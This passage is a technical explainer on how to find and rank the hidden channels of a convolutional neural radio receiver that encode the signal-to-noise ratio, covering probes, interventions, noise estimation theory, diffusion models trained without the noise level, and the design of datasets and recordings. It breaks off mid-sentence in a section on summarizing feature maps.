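# Finding the hidden units that encode a continuous physical quantity in a convolutional network, and combining per-example scores into a global ranking

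## What it means for a hidden unit to encode a physical quantity

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, which produce intermediate numbers along the way. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are right. Nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers represent, but some of them often track a recognizable property of the input, such as the angle of an object in a photograph or the amount of noise in a recording. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, tries to find which parts of a network carry such a property. When the property is a continuous physical quantity, one useful result is a ranking of the network's parts by how much information they carry about it.

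The studied network is the network under examination. The target quantity is the property that researchers look for inside it. A unit is any part of the network that receives a score.

### Channels, feature maps and residual blocks

Convolutional networks suit inputs arranged in a grid, such as images. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three cells by three. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called a feature map. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and each filter together with its map makes up a channel.

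Below, a unit is usually one channel, but it can also be a single neuron (one cell of one feature map) or an entire layer. A unit's activation is the value or values it takes on a given input.

Rectification, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A residual block runs its input through a couple of convolutions, then adds the original input to the result through a skip connection. The skip connection makes information harder to delete, because zeroing a channel inside the block doesn't change what the skip connection carries.

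### A radio receiver as the main example

Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen (2020), in *DeepRx*, trained a convolutional network to do most of the work of a 5G radio receiver. The transmitter splits a radio band into many narrow subcarriers and sends one symbol on each of them, 14 times in a row. The receiver therefore gets a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell holds a complex number that stands for a few bits (four, in the modulation scheme called 16-QAM). On the way the radio channel distorts each symbol and noise adds to it:

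$$y = Hx + n$$

Here $x$ is the transmitted symbol, $H$ is the effect of the radio channel on that cell, $n$ is the noise plus any interference, and $y$ is the received signal. The radio channel is the path through the air, which is unrelated to the other meaning of "channel" in this subject.

A classical receiver recovers the bits in steps. Some cells contain pilots, which are symbols the receiver knows in advance. In channel estimation, the receiver estimates $H$ by comparing the received pilots with the known ones. Equalization then undoes the distortion, and demapping converts each equalized symbol into soft bits. A soft bit is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the bit's two values, so it contains both a guess and a confidence level. Finally, an error-correcting decoder recovers the bits from the soft bits.

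DeepRx replaces channel estimation, equalization and demapping with a single network. It takes in the received grid, the pilots in their positions, and a raw channel estimate made by multiplying the grid and the pilots. It outputs soft bits for every position in the grid, and its training labels are the transmitted bits. In simulations without interference from neighbouring cells, DeepRx roughly matched a conventional receiver that was given the exact channel.

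Engineers describe radio conditions with a few numbers. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, usually given in decibels. At 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at −10 dB it is a tenth as strong. Delay spread measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive after bouncing off buildings and hills. Doppler spread measures how much motion spreads the signal in frequency, which indicates how fast the channel changes.

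By design, DeepRx receives none of these numbers as inputs or training labels. *A Neural Receiver for 5G NR Multi-user MIMO* (2023) describes a receiver that accepts the noise power as an optional input, and notes that without it the network can learn an implicit estimate of the SNR. Finding out whether DeepRx has learned something similar requires examining its hidden units.

Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki (2024) took up that question in *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios* (the receiver study), which supplies most of the worked material. They examined a slimmed-down DeepRx with five residual blocks, using simulated signals with signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 25 dB. In their layer names, B1-PRE means the activations after the first ReLU in the first block, and B1-POST means those after the second. B1-PRE has 64 channels, and each channel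 yields 2,688 numbers per input, one for each position in a grid of 14 symbols by 192 subcarriers.

Neural receivers have advanced since DeepRx, and *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) describes one that handles real transmissions. DeepRx is still used for comparison, and *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) uses a pretrained version from the software company MathWorks as its neural baseline.

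### Decodable, used, understood

The claim that a channel in B1-PRE encodes the SNR can mean several things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about internal representations. In the loosest usage, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires the state to carry relevant information in a format that the rest of the system could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it.

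A thermometer and a thermostat illustrate the different possibilities. A thermometer on the wall of a heated room, wired to nothing, shows how warm the room is, but breaking it doesn't affect the heating. A thermostat's reading does control the furnace, since warming the sensor with a hand shuts off the heating even in a cold room. This test gives the same result whether the thermostat contains a metal strip that bends away from an electrical contact or a chip that compares two voltages, so finding out which it uses requires opening it.

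Saying that a hidden unit encodes a physical quantity can mean that the quantity can be decoded from the unit's activation, that the network uses that activation to produce its output, or that we know how the network computes it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, temperature can be decoded from a thermometer that isn't connected to anything, while a thermostat also uses the temperature to control the heating. Understanding the mechanism means knowing how the metal strip or chip inside responds to temperature.

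To show that a quantity is decodable, researchers train a separate model, called a probe, to predict it from the unit's activations, and check that the probe beats chance on examples it has not seen. The receiver study calls the probe the explainer model and DeepRx the performer model. The result depends on the probe as well as the unit. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) define decodability relative to a family of probes and an error tolerance, and they show that a unit can carry information that no probe can turn into a good prediction. For example, if a quantity $M$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit's activation is $M^2$, the activation determines the size of $M$ exactly but not its sign. Under squared error, the best probe therefore always predicts zero, and its average error is 1, the variance of $M$.

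Probes have also failed on the receiver. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the receiver study's procedure with delay spread and the user's speed as target quantities. The probes overfitted, and for delay spread they mostly predicted values near the average. DeepRx still copes well with varying delay spread, so it may be able to compensate for echoes without producing a number that measures their spread.

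Showing that a network uses the information in a unit requires intervention. A researcher changes the unit's activation and checks whether the output changes, and whether it changes more than it would after an equally large but arbitrary alteration. Su and Zhang give an algebraic example of a value that is encoded but not used. Their network holds two independent values, $M$ and $Z$, and outputs only the sign of $Z$. A probe can read $M$ perfectly, but changing $M$ never changes the output.

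Their formal definition of use, however, applies to the network as a whole. The network uses $M$ if setting $M$ to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. A receiver meets this definition too easily, because adding noise to the signal changes the soft bits whichever units are involved. Supporting a claim about a particular unit requires altering that unit while keeping the input the same.

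Some activations in trained networks track a quantity without affecting the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to count simple shapes. They probed the patches' activations for the count and transplanted activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed to match. In the final layers, probes on patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers the probes did much worse, yet a transplant could change the answer from one to two. Part of the explanation is that a standard vision transformer takes its answer from a separate summary token, and late in the network few layers remain in which a patch can affect that token.

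This was one small model on synthetic images, but the mismatch is not an artifact of how the units were counted. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes recovered many task variables from a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, but deleting the directions the probes found hurt performance about as little as deleting random ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, one reason to expect this is that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

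The middle-layer result is the bigger problem for rankings. If a unit can matter even when a probe recovers little information from it, a low probe score is not enough reason to discard the unit.

Some writers reserve the word "representation" for cases that pass further tests. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, as when a warm hand on a thermostat makes it register the wrong room temperature. To test for misrepresentation in the receiver, one could set a unit's activation to a value typical of a noisy signal while keeping the signal clean, and check whether the soft bits become less confident.

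Even a successful intervention does not establish the mechanism behind its effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Other components may also partly compensate for the intervention, so the measured effect mixes the unit's contribution with the rest of the network's response. The paper recommends stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then using it to predict which downstream quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

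In the original DeepRx paper, Honkala and colleagues filled each quarter of the grid with a single repeated 16-QAM symbol, a pattern that almost never occurs in real data. The bits that depend on a symbol's phase had an error rate of only 0.009, but those that also depend on its magnitude had an error rate of 0.34, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The network apparently relies on the normal mix of data symbols to estimate signal strength. This is evidence about the network's computation, but it comes only from inputs and outputs, so it doesn't identify any hidden unit that encodes signal strength. Honkala and colleagues also warned that they could not claim the network performs channel estimation or equalization in the traditional sense, and called what exactly happens inside a trained network an open question.

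### Local scores and global rankings

A local score is a unit's score on a single example. In the receiver study it is a squared prediction error. If $q_i$ is the true SNR of example $i$ and $\hat{q}_{u,i}$ is what the probe for unit $u$ predicts, the local score is

$$e_u(i) = (q_i - \hat{q}_{u,i})^2$$

and the global score is its average over all $N$ examples:

$$E_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_u(i)$$

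Sorting the units by $E_u$, smallest first, gives a global ranking, which is supposed to hold for the network as a whole. Averaging is only one way to combine local scores, and the ranking can depend on the method.

"Local" and "global" have slightly different meanings elsewhere. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call an interpretation local when it concerns which parts of one data point affect the prediction, and global when it concerns which features matter in general. Scores of that kind are attributions, which measure how much something contributed to an output. The receiver study's scores instead measure how well a probe can read the SNR, so they rank units by decodability. Ranking units by how much the network uses them would require local scores from interventions, such as the rise in bit errors when a researcher silences a unit.

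### What engineers and scientists want from a ranking

The most obvious purpose is debugging: if a receiver fails on weak signals, it helps to know which layers carry information about the noise level and whether they still do in the failing cases. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, argue that network operators need explanations in radio terms such as channel quality, because the raw importance scores common in image recognition mean little to them. They also warn that explanations do not make a model trustworthy, citing work on models that had readable activation maps but relied too heavily on power-related cues and failed under practical impairments.

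A second use is pruning, the removal of parts that a network can do without. This is where the distinction between decodable and used matters most in practice. The receiver study found two channels in B1-PRE with much less information about SNR than the rest, and suggested that it may be possible to remove them without harm. That may be right, but the probe scores alone don't support it, since a channel with little information about SNR could still carry other information needed to compute the soft bits.

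Scientists also want to check whether a network's internal organization is physically plausible. In their 2025 follow-up, Tuononen and colleagues looked for distinct clusters in DeepRx's activations and instead found a continuum along which the SNR changed gradually. This organization seems physically plausible, because classical receivers also adapt smoothly to noise, with no thresholds between regimes.

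The same activations can help flag unfamiliar inputs. The follow-up tested signals with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, far above the 300-nanosecond maximum in DeepRx's training data. An older clustering method accepted 15.6% of them as familiar, while the improved method accepted only two signals. However, the improved method recognized only 79% of ordinary signals, compared with 92% for the older one, and the test covered a single scenario. The improved method also analyzed whole layers, and a good ranking might show which channels within them are worth monitoring.

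The order of the steps toward such a ranking matters. A researcher first checks how much of the target quantity is visible in the input and whether the task requires it. The researcher then prepares the examples, records activations, and applies probes and direct estimates of mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the quantity from knowing the activations. Removing units or changing their values then tests whether the network uses this information. Local scores are worth combining into a global ranking only after these tests, and the researcher then checks whether the ranking holds on new data and after retraining. The units that remain at the top are the place to start looking for a mechanism.

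## What the input already reveals and what the task requires

How to interpret a probe's result depends partly on whether the target quantity can be estimated from the input alone and whether the network needs it for its task. Neither answer depends on the hidden units. If a short formula recovers the noise level from the raw input, finding the noise level in a hidden unit is not very surprising. If the correct output doesn't depend on the noise level, training doesn't reward the network for preserving it, though it may survive in the activations anyway.

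### Estimating the noise level from one input

Suppose an image contains nothing but Gaussian noise, with $d$ independent pixels $n_1, \dots, n_d$ of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The obvious estimate of the variance is the average squared pixel:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} n_j^2$$

The fourth moment of a Gaussian is $3\sigma^4$, so each squared pixel has mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $3\sigma^4 - \sigma^4 = 2\sigma^4$. Averaging $d$ independent terms divides that variance by $d$, so the estimate has standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/d}$ and relative error $\sqrt{2/d}$. For a 64×64 grayscale image, which has 4,096 pixels, the error is about 2.2%, or 0.1 dB, compared with the 35 dB range of the signals in the receiver study.

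Real inputs also contain a signal, which the estimator has to separate from the noise. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, blended an image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ as $z = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, where $t$ sets the noise level, and calculated how precisely $z$ determines $t$. For a dataset with a single image, the standard deviation of $t$ given $z$ is about $t/\sqrt{2d}$, or 1.1% of $t$ with 4,096 pixels. This agrees with the calculation above, because a small relative error in a standard deviation is half the relative error in the variance. In their simulation with 15,000 animal photographs, one noisy image still narrowed $t$ to a small range.

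The easiest clue to the noise level is total power, but preprocessing can remove it. Chávez (2026), in *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, analyzes inputs of the form $\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$, where $a$ is the weight on the clean image's power and the noise has variance 1. If the clean image has average squared value $C$, the average squared value of the mixture approaches

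$$aC + (1-a) = 1 + a(C-1)$$

as the number of pixels grows. When $C$ differs from 1, this number reveals $a$. When someone has normalized the images so that $C = 1$, it equals 1 at every noise level. Chávez argues that small regions still contain the clue, since a patch of clear sky has a $C$ far below 1 and a patch of dense texture has one far above. That is a hypothesis about how networks recover the noise level, and the experiments did not test it directly. Radio receivers often scale incoming signals to a fixed power as well, so the same caution applies to them.

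The general theory comes from work on blind denoising, which means removing noise of unknown strength. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, proved that a single noisy input pins down the noise level if the clean signals have low intrinsic dimension. They define the intrinsic dimension $k$ as 1 plus the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover all possible clean signals. Photographs seem to qualify, because most grids of random pixel values look nothing like a photograph. The proof assumes that the signals have finite average power and that $d$ exceeds a large constant times $k$ (plus a term for the range of noise levels). The relative squared error in the noise precision $1/\sigma^2$ is then at most of order

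$$\frac{1}{d} + \frac{k^2}{d^2}$$

In a synthetic test with signals of intrinsic dimension 2, a blind generator failed when the ambient dimension was also 2, because its noise estimates were poor. It worked when the ambient dimension was 500.

That result concerns an ideal estimator, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained a real one. It has four convolutional layers, with 3×3 filters and 64 channels in the intermediate layers. It estimated the noise level of photographs almost perfectly, even somewhat beyond its training range. The researchers needed it only as a measuring tool and kept it small because the task is simple.

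A large input is not enough by itself, however, because variation in the signal can imitate a change in the noise, as Shen (2026) explains in *A Statistical Theory for Blind Denoising*. For example, if the signal is random grain whose strength varies from one input to the next, strong grain with little noise looks like weak grain with a lot of noise, and extra pixels don't help. Shen derived minimax rates, meaning the error of the best possible estimator on the hardest signal distribution in a class. For signals of low intrinsic dimension, the best rate is $1/d + k^2/d^2$ up to logarithmic factors, so no estimator can substantially improve on the earlier bound. The second term is larger when $k$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a 64×64 image.

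Shen also considered strongly log-concave signals, whose distribution has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian. These signals can vary in all $d$ directions, so low intrinsic dimension isn't required. The best squared error is then of order $(1 + 1/\alpha)^2/d$, where a larger $\alpha$ means a more tightly concentrated signal. A simple estimator achieves this rate by measuring the input's power around the signal's mean, subtracting the power that the signal contributes on average, and dividing by $d$. Both results assume that the exact distribution of clean signals is known and that the noise level lies in a fixed range. A trained network has to learn the distribution from examples, so these rates limit its accuracy rather than predict it.

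Neither condition fits a radio grid full of data. A grid of 14 by 192 complex cells holds 5,376 real numbers, so $d = 5376$. If every cell contains a freely chosen 16-QAM symbol, there are $16^{2688}$ possible grids, and the logarithm of that number is about 7,450, which is larger than $d$. Pilots and error-correcting codes reduce this logarithm, but usually not to a small fraction of $d$. The signal distribution isn't log-concave either, since the possible signals are separate points. The SNR may still be easy to estimate, because the receiver knows the pilots and the radio channel usually changes smoothly from one cell to the next, so most of the jitter between channel estimates at neighbouring pilots comes from noise. DeepRx receives a raw channel estimate as part of its input.

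All of this lowers the value of a good probe result in an early layer. Suppose a filter with arbitrary weights $w_j$ slides over pure noise. Its output is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2$, and after a ReLU the average of the feature map is close to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

This is proportional to $\sigma$ whatever the weights are, so a probe could read the noise level from an untrained filter's map. DeepRx's B1-PRE layer is close enough to the input for this to be a concern. A high probe score there could come from training or from averaging, and distinguishing these requires comparing the score with those from the raw input and an untrained network.

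### When the right answer depends on the noise

The simplest example of whether a task needs the noise level is binary signalling. A transmitter sends $x = +1$ or $x = -1$ with equal probability, and the receiver gets $y = x + n$, where $n$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x=+1)}{p(y \mid x=-1)} = \frac{(y+1)^2 - (y-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2y}{\sigma^2}$$

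Suppose the receiver gets $y = 0.5$. If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the logarithm of the ratio is 4, and the probability that the transmitter sent $+1$ is 98%. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the logarithm is 1 and the probability is 73%. The best guess is $+1$ both times because a hard decision depends only on the sign of $y$, but the confidence in that guess also depends on the noise.

A receiver that outputs only hard decisions can therefore ignore the noise level in this example, while one that outputs soft bits, like DeepRx, can't. For inputs with $y = 0.5$, if the true variance is 1 and the receiver uses 0.25, it assigns 98% confidence to decisions that are right 73% of the time. The average cross-entropy, the usual training loss for predicting bits, would then be about 1.09, compared with 0.58 for the correct confidence.

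The need to know the SNR is limited in two ways. Multiplying all soft bits by the same constant doesn't change which message is most likely, so some decoders tolerate a receiver that is uniformly overconfident. And if the signal has amplitude $A$ instead of 1, the formula becomes $2Ay/\sigma^2$, so the task requires the factor $A/\sigma^2$, which a network could compute without any unit that encodes the SNR itself.

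Image denoising also depends on the noise level. Kadkhodaie and colleagues took a denoiser that accepts the noise level as an input and gave it wrong values. Its error was lowest at the true value. A value that was too low left noise in the image, and one that was too high blurred it.

### Taking the noise level away from generative models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Most of them receive the current noise level as an extra input, which is called noise conditioning. Sun and colleagues trained a range of these models with and without this input on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better.

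| Model and sampling method | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|
| iDDPM, random | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| DDIM, deterministic, 100 steps | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| DDIM, random, 100 steps | 8.07 | 10.85 |
| EDM, deterministic | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| iCT (consistency model), 2 steps | 2.59 | 3.57 |
| Flow matching, deterministic, 100 steps | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| uEDM, deterministic | 2.04 | 2.23 |

Most models got somewhat worse without the noise level. Flow matching, which learns a velocity from noise toward images, improved with the simple sampler in the table, but its score worsened from 2.53 to 2.63 with a more elaborate one. Sun and colleagues designed uEDM specifically to work without the noise level. Only DDIM with deterministic sampling failed outright. Its images had recognizable shapes but also leftover noise or oversaturated colors.

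The failure seems to come more from the sampling procedure than from the missing noise level. DDIM's network predicts the noise in the image, and *The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) shows that the sampler multiplies this prediction by a factor that grows as one over the remaining noise. Near the end of sampling, a tiny error about the noise level therefore becomes a large error in the image. For flow matching, the factor stays at 1. The paper illustrates this with points on two-dimensional circles, embedded in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, both methods produced diffuse samples when the network wasn't given the noise level. Flow matching produced clean samples from 8 dimensions up, but noise prediction did so only at 128, where the input reveals the noise level almost exactly.

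Chávez disputes that noise prediction is inherently unstable without the noise level. In Chávez's experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the noise level improved the FID of a convolutional noise-prediction model from 52.67 to 41.18 and that of a transformer from 51.32 to 34.74. On a dataset of faces, the convolutional model improved from 69.82 to 63.63, while the transformer barely changed. However, these baselines are far weaker than the models in the table, so the improvements are little evidence about well-trained generators. The table is better evidence that noise prediction isn't always unstable, since iDDPM also predicts noise and only worsened from 3.13 to 5.51. Its sampler adds fresh randomness at every step, and Sun and colleagues found that more randomness steadily improved blind DDIM too. They suspect that randomness lets errors cancel instead of accumulating.

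These experiments removed a label, and the noise itself stayed in the image. If $f_t$ is the best possible output for noise level $t$, the best output for a network that receives only $z$ is

$$f^*(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_t(z) \mid z\right]$$

This is an average over the noise levels that could have produced $z$. When $t$ can be inferred from $z$ with little uncertainty, the average is nearly the same as the output of a network that is given $t$. Kadkhodaie and colleagues confirmed this for single denoising steps. Their blind network removed noise from photographs of faces and bedrooms as well as an otherwise identical network that received the noise level as an input.

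So the noise level can be necessary for the task while the label is redundant. This doesn't prove that a blind network must contain an estimate of the noise level somewhere. Sun and colleagues tried a version in which a small separate network predicted $t$ and passed it to the generator, and another in which the two networks trained together without ever receiving the true $t$. Both performed about as well as the plain blind network. This result is consistent with all three being subject to the same uncertainty about $t$, but it doesn't show that the plain network computes a similar number internally.

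### Adapting without a noise unit

Some networks have a built-in way to adapt. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed every additive constant, or bias, from denoising networks, including those in batch normalization. What remains is a sequence of weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ with ReLUs between them. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too, because the signs don't change. The factor therefore passes through every layer:

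$$f(\alpha y) = W_L R(\cdots R(W_1 \alpha y)) = \alpha W_L R(\cdots R(W_1 y)) = \alpha f(y)$$

Here $R$ is the ReLU. The same argument applies to every intermediate layer, so doubling the input doubles every activation in the network.

Mohan and colleagues trained networks with noise of standard deviation 0 to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and then tested them at 90. The ordinary network performed badly, while the version without biases matched the state of the art. The pattern held across four architectures. For any particular input, an ordinary network's output is $A_y y + b_y$, a matrix times the input plus a term that combines all the biases. This bias term was small at the noise levels used in training and grew very rapidly above them.

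In the bias-free network only $A_y$ is left, and each of its rows describes how the network averages input pixels to produce one output pixel. As the noise increased, these averages spread over wider areas but still followed the edges in the image. The matrix also preserved fewer independent patterns, their number falling roughly as $1/\sigma$. Both changes happen because noise alters which ReLUs are active, and so alters $A_y$. The network can therefore adapt without a unit that measures the noise and passes the result on. The scaling rule still allows such a unit, since the response of a channel that detects fine grain would also grow with $\sigma$ in a bias-free network.

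Under this rule, doubling both the signal and the noise doubles every activation in a bias-free network but leaves the SNR unchanged. If the overall power of the inputs varies, no single activation can determine the SNR, so a probe has to use ratios between activations. The absolute noise level, however, may be visible in the size of many activations.

Something similar happens in a network that doesn't follow the rule exactly. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, examined the channels of a blind U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it. It uses layer normalization, which rescales activations, so the scaling rule can't by itself explain its behavior. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the middle block over all positions and many samples of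 noise to get 512 numbers for each image and noise level. More noise mostly increased the numbers together, with little change in their proportions, which reflected the content of the image.

The channels fell roughly into two groups. Selective channels responded to a small share of images, such as those with dog faces or a bird on a branch. Common channels responded to most images and had larger activations. Neither group looks like a set of noise detectors, because a selective channel reveals little about the noise in the many images that don't activate it, and the common channels were the most stable as the noise changed. The study didn't train probes for the noise level, so how these channels would rank is unknown, but a search for the noise unit in such a network might well return a long list of channels with similar scores. In the receiver study, the B1-PRE channels had similar scores,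 apart from two weak ones.

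## Preparing the inputs and recording the activations

The examples in a dataset determine what a good probe score means. If louder inputs always have a higher SNR, a unit that tracks only loudness will look like an SNR unit. This is easier to prevent with simulated radio signals than with recorded ones, because the researcher chooses the noise level of every example.

### The range and scale of the target quantity

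The range of the physical quantity should match the conditions the network works in. In their 2025 follow-up, Tuononen and colleagues drew the SNR uniformly between −10 and 25 dB, as in DeepRx's training. A uniform variable over 35 dB has a standard deviation of $35/\sqrt{12}$, or 10.1 dB, which is the typical error of a probe that always predicts the middle value. A probe with a typical error of 2 dB therefore explains 96% of the variance. Over a 5 dB range, the standard deviation is 1.4 dB and the same probe would do worse than a constant guess, so scores from datasets with different ranges aren't comparable.

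The range also has to be wide compared with what one input can resolve. The follow-up's signals have a bandwidth of 5.76 MHz, so they can separate echoes only if they arrive at least about 174 nanoseconds apart, while the delay spreads ran from 10 to 300 nanoseconds. Tuononen and colleagues think this limit contributed to the failure of their delay-spread probes. The user's speed is similarly hard to estimate because DeepRx receives only one half-millisecond transmission slot, while classical receivers use tens of consecutive slots. In such cases, a poor score may reflect the length or bandwidth of the examples more than the network.

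SNR can be expressed in decibels or as a plain ratio, and the choice greatly changes the mix of examples when values are drawn uniformly. The range from −10 to 25 dB corresponds to ratios from 0.1 to 316. Drawing the ratio uniformly would put 97% of the examples above 10 dB and fewer than 0.3% below 0 dB, where the noise is stronger than the signal. Drawing uniformly in decibels puts 29% below 0 dB.

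The scale also determines how much each error counts. At a ratio $r$, a small error of $\delta$ decibels changes the ratio by about

$$\Delta r \approx \frac{\ln 10}{10}\, r\,\delta \approx 0.23\, r\,\delta$$

Squaring this gives a weight proportional to $r^2$. The same small error in decibels would count ten million times as much at 25 dB as at −10 dB, so a global score in linear units would depend almost entirely on the cleanest signals. In decibels, a 1 dB error counts equally everywhere, which is usually the better default for a quantity that spans several orders of magnitude. A researcher who cares more about weak signals can add explicit weights.

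### Separating the SNR from everything else

When the SNR changes, at most one of signal power, noise power and their total can stay constant. With the signal power fixed at 1, the total falls from 11 at −10 dB to 1.003 at 25 dB. With the noise power fixed at 1, the total rises from 1.1 to 317 over the same range. A unit that responds only to total power would predict the SNR well in both datasets, but its activation would fall with SNR in the first and rise in the second. Fixing the total doesn't solve the problem, because the signal's share of it grows with the SNR.

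A better approach is to multiply each received grid by a random gain, drawn independently of the SNR. This changes all three powers but not their ratios. DeepRx takes both the grid and the raw channel estimate as input, so the estimate has to be recomputed from the rescaled grid. The gains should stay within the range covered in training, because otherwise the experiment tests how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

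Modulation is another confound. Real networks send more bits per symbol when conditions are good, so in recorded traffic a unit that distinguishes dense from sparse modulation would predict the SNR. The follow-up used 16-QAM throughout, which removes the problem but limits the results to 16-QAM. The alternative is to vary the modulation independently of the SNR, which takes more data but shows whether a result holds across modulations.

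The follow-up did vary the radio channel. About half of its examples came from a standard model without a direct path between transmitter and receiver, and half from one with a direct path. The simulator drew the SNR, delay spread and Doppler shift from uniform distributions. If direct paths had been more common at high SNR, as they tend to be in a real city, a unit that detects direct paths could have been mistaken for an SNR unit. A simple check for such correlations is to train a small model to predict the SNR from the other known variables alone, such as total power, channel model and speed. The model should do no better than a constant guess.

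The SNR label can mean either the simulator's target SNR or the actual SNR of each example. The DeepRx example published by MathWorks passes each signal through a fading channel and then adds noise at a target SNR. Fading makes the received power rise and fall as echoes reinforce or cancel each other, so if a simulator sets the noise relative to the average signal power, an example's actual SNR can differ from its label. In the worst case, with one antenna, no direct path and equal fading at all frequencies, the difference has a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB. Even a perfect probe would then appear to make errors of that size. If the probe should predict the SNR of the individual example, computing the label from that example's received signal power avoids this problem.

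### Inputs that share a signal

Independent sampling removes confounds on average. Pairs of inputs that differ only in noise level remove them example by example. A researcher can generate several versions of each signal as

$$y_{i,k} = H_i x_i + \sigma_k \epsilon_i$$

where $i$ labels the signal, $\epsilon_i$ is a fixed pattern of noise with variance 1, and $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. The transmitted symbols, the radio channel and the noise pattern stay the same, so any difference between two activations comes from the change in $\sigma_k$.

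Suppose the mean of a feature map varies by 0.3 from one signal to another, and lowering the SNR from 10 to 5 dB raises it by 0.1. The variation between signals mostly hides this rise when the inputs are unrelated, but it cancels when the same signal is compared at both SNRs. Amplifying the cleaner input to the total power of the noisier one shows how much of the difference comes from power alone. Repeating the measurement with fresh noise on the same signal at the same SNR shows how much the activation changes by chance.

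All versions of a signal must go into the same split (training, validation or test). Otherwise a flexible probe can memorize a signal's activations at 5 dB and use them as a reference when the same signal appears in the test set at 8 dB. It would have no such reference for a new signal, so the test score would overstate the probe's accuracy. The same rule applies to crops from one photograph or consecutive slots from one transmission. Error bars should also account for this grouping, because 2,000 signals at eight noise levels make 16,000 inputs but only 2,000 independent signals.

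### Where to record

In DeepRx, the main path through each residual block applies batch normalization, a ReLU and a convolution, then repeats all three. The PRE and POST activations are the outputs of the two ReLUs and the inputs to the convolutions that follow, which makes them a natural choice for studying what information the network could use.

Information missing from B1-PRE can still reach later layers through the skip connection, which branches off before the first normalization and so carries the negative values that the ReLU removes. Recording the block's input as well would show whether the information was already absent there or the ReLU had removed it.

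B1-PRE is also farther from the input than its name suggests. In the architecture described in the follow-up, three smaller residual blocks and several other layers come before B1. A noise estimate found at B1-PRE may reflect a good deal of earlier processing, so a comparison with an untrained network should include those layers too.

The type of normalization affects the choice of recording site. After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so it loses no information unless the multiplier is zero. Layer normalization instead computes its scale from the current input. If all the values entering the layer double, its output stays nearly the same, so information carried by their overall magnitude can be present just before the layer and absent just after it.

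If the researcher forgets to switch the network from training mode to evaluation mode, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so an example's activations depend on the other examples in the batch. If each batch contained a single noise level, this would remove much of the difference in activations between noise levels that the experiment is meant to detect.

### Summarizing a feature map

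The 64 channels of B1-PRE yield 172,032 numbers per input. Storing them for 40,000 inputs takes about 27.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. In the receiver study, Tuononen and colleagues used convolutional probes, which can process full maps. Many other methods need a shorter summary, such as the mean, the variance or a histogram. A poor choice of summary can completely hide the target quantity.

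Suppose a filter's response to pure noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, where $s$ grows in proportion to the noise. The mean of the feature map is then 0 at every noise level, apart from sampling error. After a ReLU, only the positive half contributes, which is where the earlier formula for an untrained filter comes from:

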